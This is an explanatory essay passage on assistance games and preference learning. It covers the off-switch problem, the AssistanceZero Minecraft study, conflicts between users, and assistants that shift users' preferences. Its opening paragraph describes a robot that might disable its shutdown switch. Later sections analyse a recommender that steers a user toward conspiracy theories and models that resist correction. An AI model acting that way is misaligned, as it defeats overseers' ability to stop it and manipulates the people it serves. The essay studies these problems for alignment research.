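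Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their argument assumes the robot can learn about *U* only from the user's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. They also left open what happens when the robot's model of the user is wrong. As such a robot becomes more confident in its mistaken belief, it loses its reason to wait for the user's decision.

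One reply is to make shutdown independent of the robot's doubts about the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, with a value that doesn't depend on what the robot is doing. The robot should neither block the command nor trigger it, and should otherwise work normally. In principle, even a robot that is certain about the sheet of paper would stop. An emergency stop can't replace preference inference, though. It can keep the robot from cutting another slice of apple, but the robot would still have to infer that the user wanted the apple whole.

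### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the robot has to consider many possible preferences as it plans. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the assumption that the human is fully rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for games in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in one step.

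*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger game, set in the block-building video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

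PPO, a standard training method, produced an assistant that built essentially nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves.

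The assistant also needed to practise with a realistic simulated person. Assistants did worst when they trained with programs that built almost optimally, which completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. The researchers had better results with a program that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

They compared the finished assistant with one trained to imitate an expert human helper. The second and third columns below show results from tests with the simulated person, and the last column shows average ratings by 16 people on a scale from 1 to 5.

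| Helper | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by helper | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitates an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the rest.

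This is good evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal while helping with it, but weaker evidence about preferences in a home. Every participant had an exact blueprint, whereas people at home often work out what they want along the way. A misplaced block is also easy to remove. The game has no off switch, so it can't test whether the assistant would accept being stopped.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the user's task. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask questions, but it would also inherit the faults of simulated users.

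### When the robot has learned the preference correctly

#### A request that endangers someone

Suppose a user likes pan handles to point outwards because they are easier to grab, and there is a toddler in the house. The robot has learned this preference perfectly. In the assistance game, the robot's reward is the same as the user's, so it gives the child's safety only as much weight as the user does.

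If the user has forgotten about the toddler, a warning serves the user's own preferences. The case is harder if the user hears the warning and insists. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that robots, like human employees, should take into account that their community regards some actions as wrong, even if nobody wrote this into their instructions. A robot built this way would turn the handle inwards whatever the user prefers, because leaving it sticking out is negligent.

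#### Two people who want different things

The original assistance game has one human. Researchers usually extend it to several people by adding up their rewards, perhaps with weights. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this approach. If every person and the robot satisfy certain axioms of rational choice, and the robot always follows unanimous preferences, then the robot's objective must be a weighted sum of the people's objectives.

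Suppose music in the kitchen is worth 6 points an evening to Ana and −5 to Ben, and silence is worth 0 to both. If the robot weights them equally, music scores one point more than silence, so the robot plays it every evening. Over ten evenings, Ana gains 60 points and Ben loses 50. Many people would consider it fairer to alternate music and silence, but Ana would then gain 30 points and Ben would lose 25, for a total of 5 instead of 10.

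The robot also has no firm basis for comparing the two scales. Ben would make the same choices if all his scores were doubled, so the robot can't tell from his choices which scale is right. But doubling would make music worth −10 to him, and the robot would then choose silence every evening. Learning more about each person's ranking doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

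#### A robot that changes what its user wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant may know exactly what she wanted originally and what she wants now, and still not know which preference to follow.

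The problem becomes worse if the assistant can influence its user. In another of the paper's examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to like them if a recommendation system kept showing them to him. The first one lowers his satisfaction by 100 points, and each later one raises it by 100 because he has changed. A system that maximises his satisfaction over three steps or more will therefore make him like conspiracy theories. Similarly, a home robot that can more easily put everything on open shelves could learn that its user stops minding after a month.

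A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each.

| What the agent maximises | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, as the user then judges it | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Satisfaction as the user judges it at the end | Ignores any objection the user had before being influenced |
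| Satisfaction by the user's original preferences | Can stop the user from changing their mind |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the user would have developed without the agent | Gives up on helping the user develop better ones |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | May leave the agent almost nothing to do |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Still allows quick manipulation, and limits what the agent can do |
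| Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Improvements over doing nothing that every possible version of the user would accept | Often permits only doing nothing |

Their examples are tiny and invented, but one example is enough to show that an objective can fail. They also assume that the agent knows every version of the user's preferences, so better inference would not remove these flaws. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

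### Three views of what to do about it

The strength of **learning preferences while staying uncertain about them** is that one idea explains a lot. A robot that tries to serve its user without fully knowing what the user wants has a reason to ask questions, learn from corrections and let the user stop it, with no separate rule for each. Supporters can treat overconfidence and bad models of people as engineering problems, and AssistanceZero gives some reason to think these problems can be solved. They can also answer part of the objection about danger, because most users care about toddlers, and a robot that infers their broader wishes would hesitate over the pan. The approach helps less when the user doesn't care or when two users disagree.

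**Following the norms of a role.** *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from deeper values, preferences change, and some are unacceptable. It says an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant avoids assuming that it knows what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them, doesn't manipulate them, and may refuse requests that would harm others. This approach deals directly with the cases of the pan and Bob, and it gives Ana and Ben something to appeal to besides the strength of their feelings.

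Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the assistant must still learn each user's preferences to help, but norms determine how it uses them. Their proposal therefore doesn't prevent misread preferences, though it could limit the damage. An agent that learns norms from people's judgements can misread them for the same reasons it misreads preferences. For example, if every training example of a dangerous pan involved a toddler, the agent might not protect a visiting grandparent.

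One view is that household misreadings are ordinary product errors. A mistakenly sliced apple is like a confusing dial on a washing machine, in that the user notices the problem, complains and gets it fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that learning a reward function is reasonable for systems with a narrow scope, such as robot vacuums. A poorly learned reward can still cause harm, but the harm does not reliably extend beyond the task.

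Household errors may also reveal little about more powerful systems. When the models that Xu and colleagues tested put objects in the wrong place, it was mostly because they lacked information about the user, and they used that information once they had it. A common worry about more powerful systems is that they might know what people want and do something else, which can't be detected by a test in which the agent doesn't know what the user wants.

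However, the comparison with appliances holds only if users notice the error in time. They may not notice a slow change in their habits, and they can't undo a burn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result also gives a reason to expect the same incomplete objective to do more harm as robots become more capable, at least if nobody revises it.

### What evidence would separate them

To compare preferences with norms, researchers could give an agent everyone's true preferences and then present it with the pan, the music and a chance to influence its user. Everyone affected, including people who gave no instructions, would judge the result. If the agent still endangered the child or always sided with Ana, inferring preferences more accurately would not fix the problem. If people accepted what it did, explicit norms would add little. The norms approach needs a separate test, in which an agent learns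 standards from some households and applies them in others with different customs.

If the product-error view is right, a misread preference should do little harm even in a more capable agent. Researchers could test this by planting the same wrong preference in a series of increasingly capable agents and measuring how much harm each does before its user notices, and whether the correction lasts. If the harm grows with capability, the comparison with a washing machine fails, and household errors are an early example of a more serious problem.

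Researchers could also check whether the models that resist correction in a simulated kitchen also tend to resist it when writing software or managing someone's accounts. If the two were uncorrelated, kitchen results would be weak evidence about other systems. A correlation would be harder to interpret, because a model that is better calibrated in general might do well in both settings. Researchers would therefore need to compare models with similar calibration.
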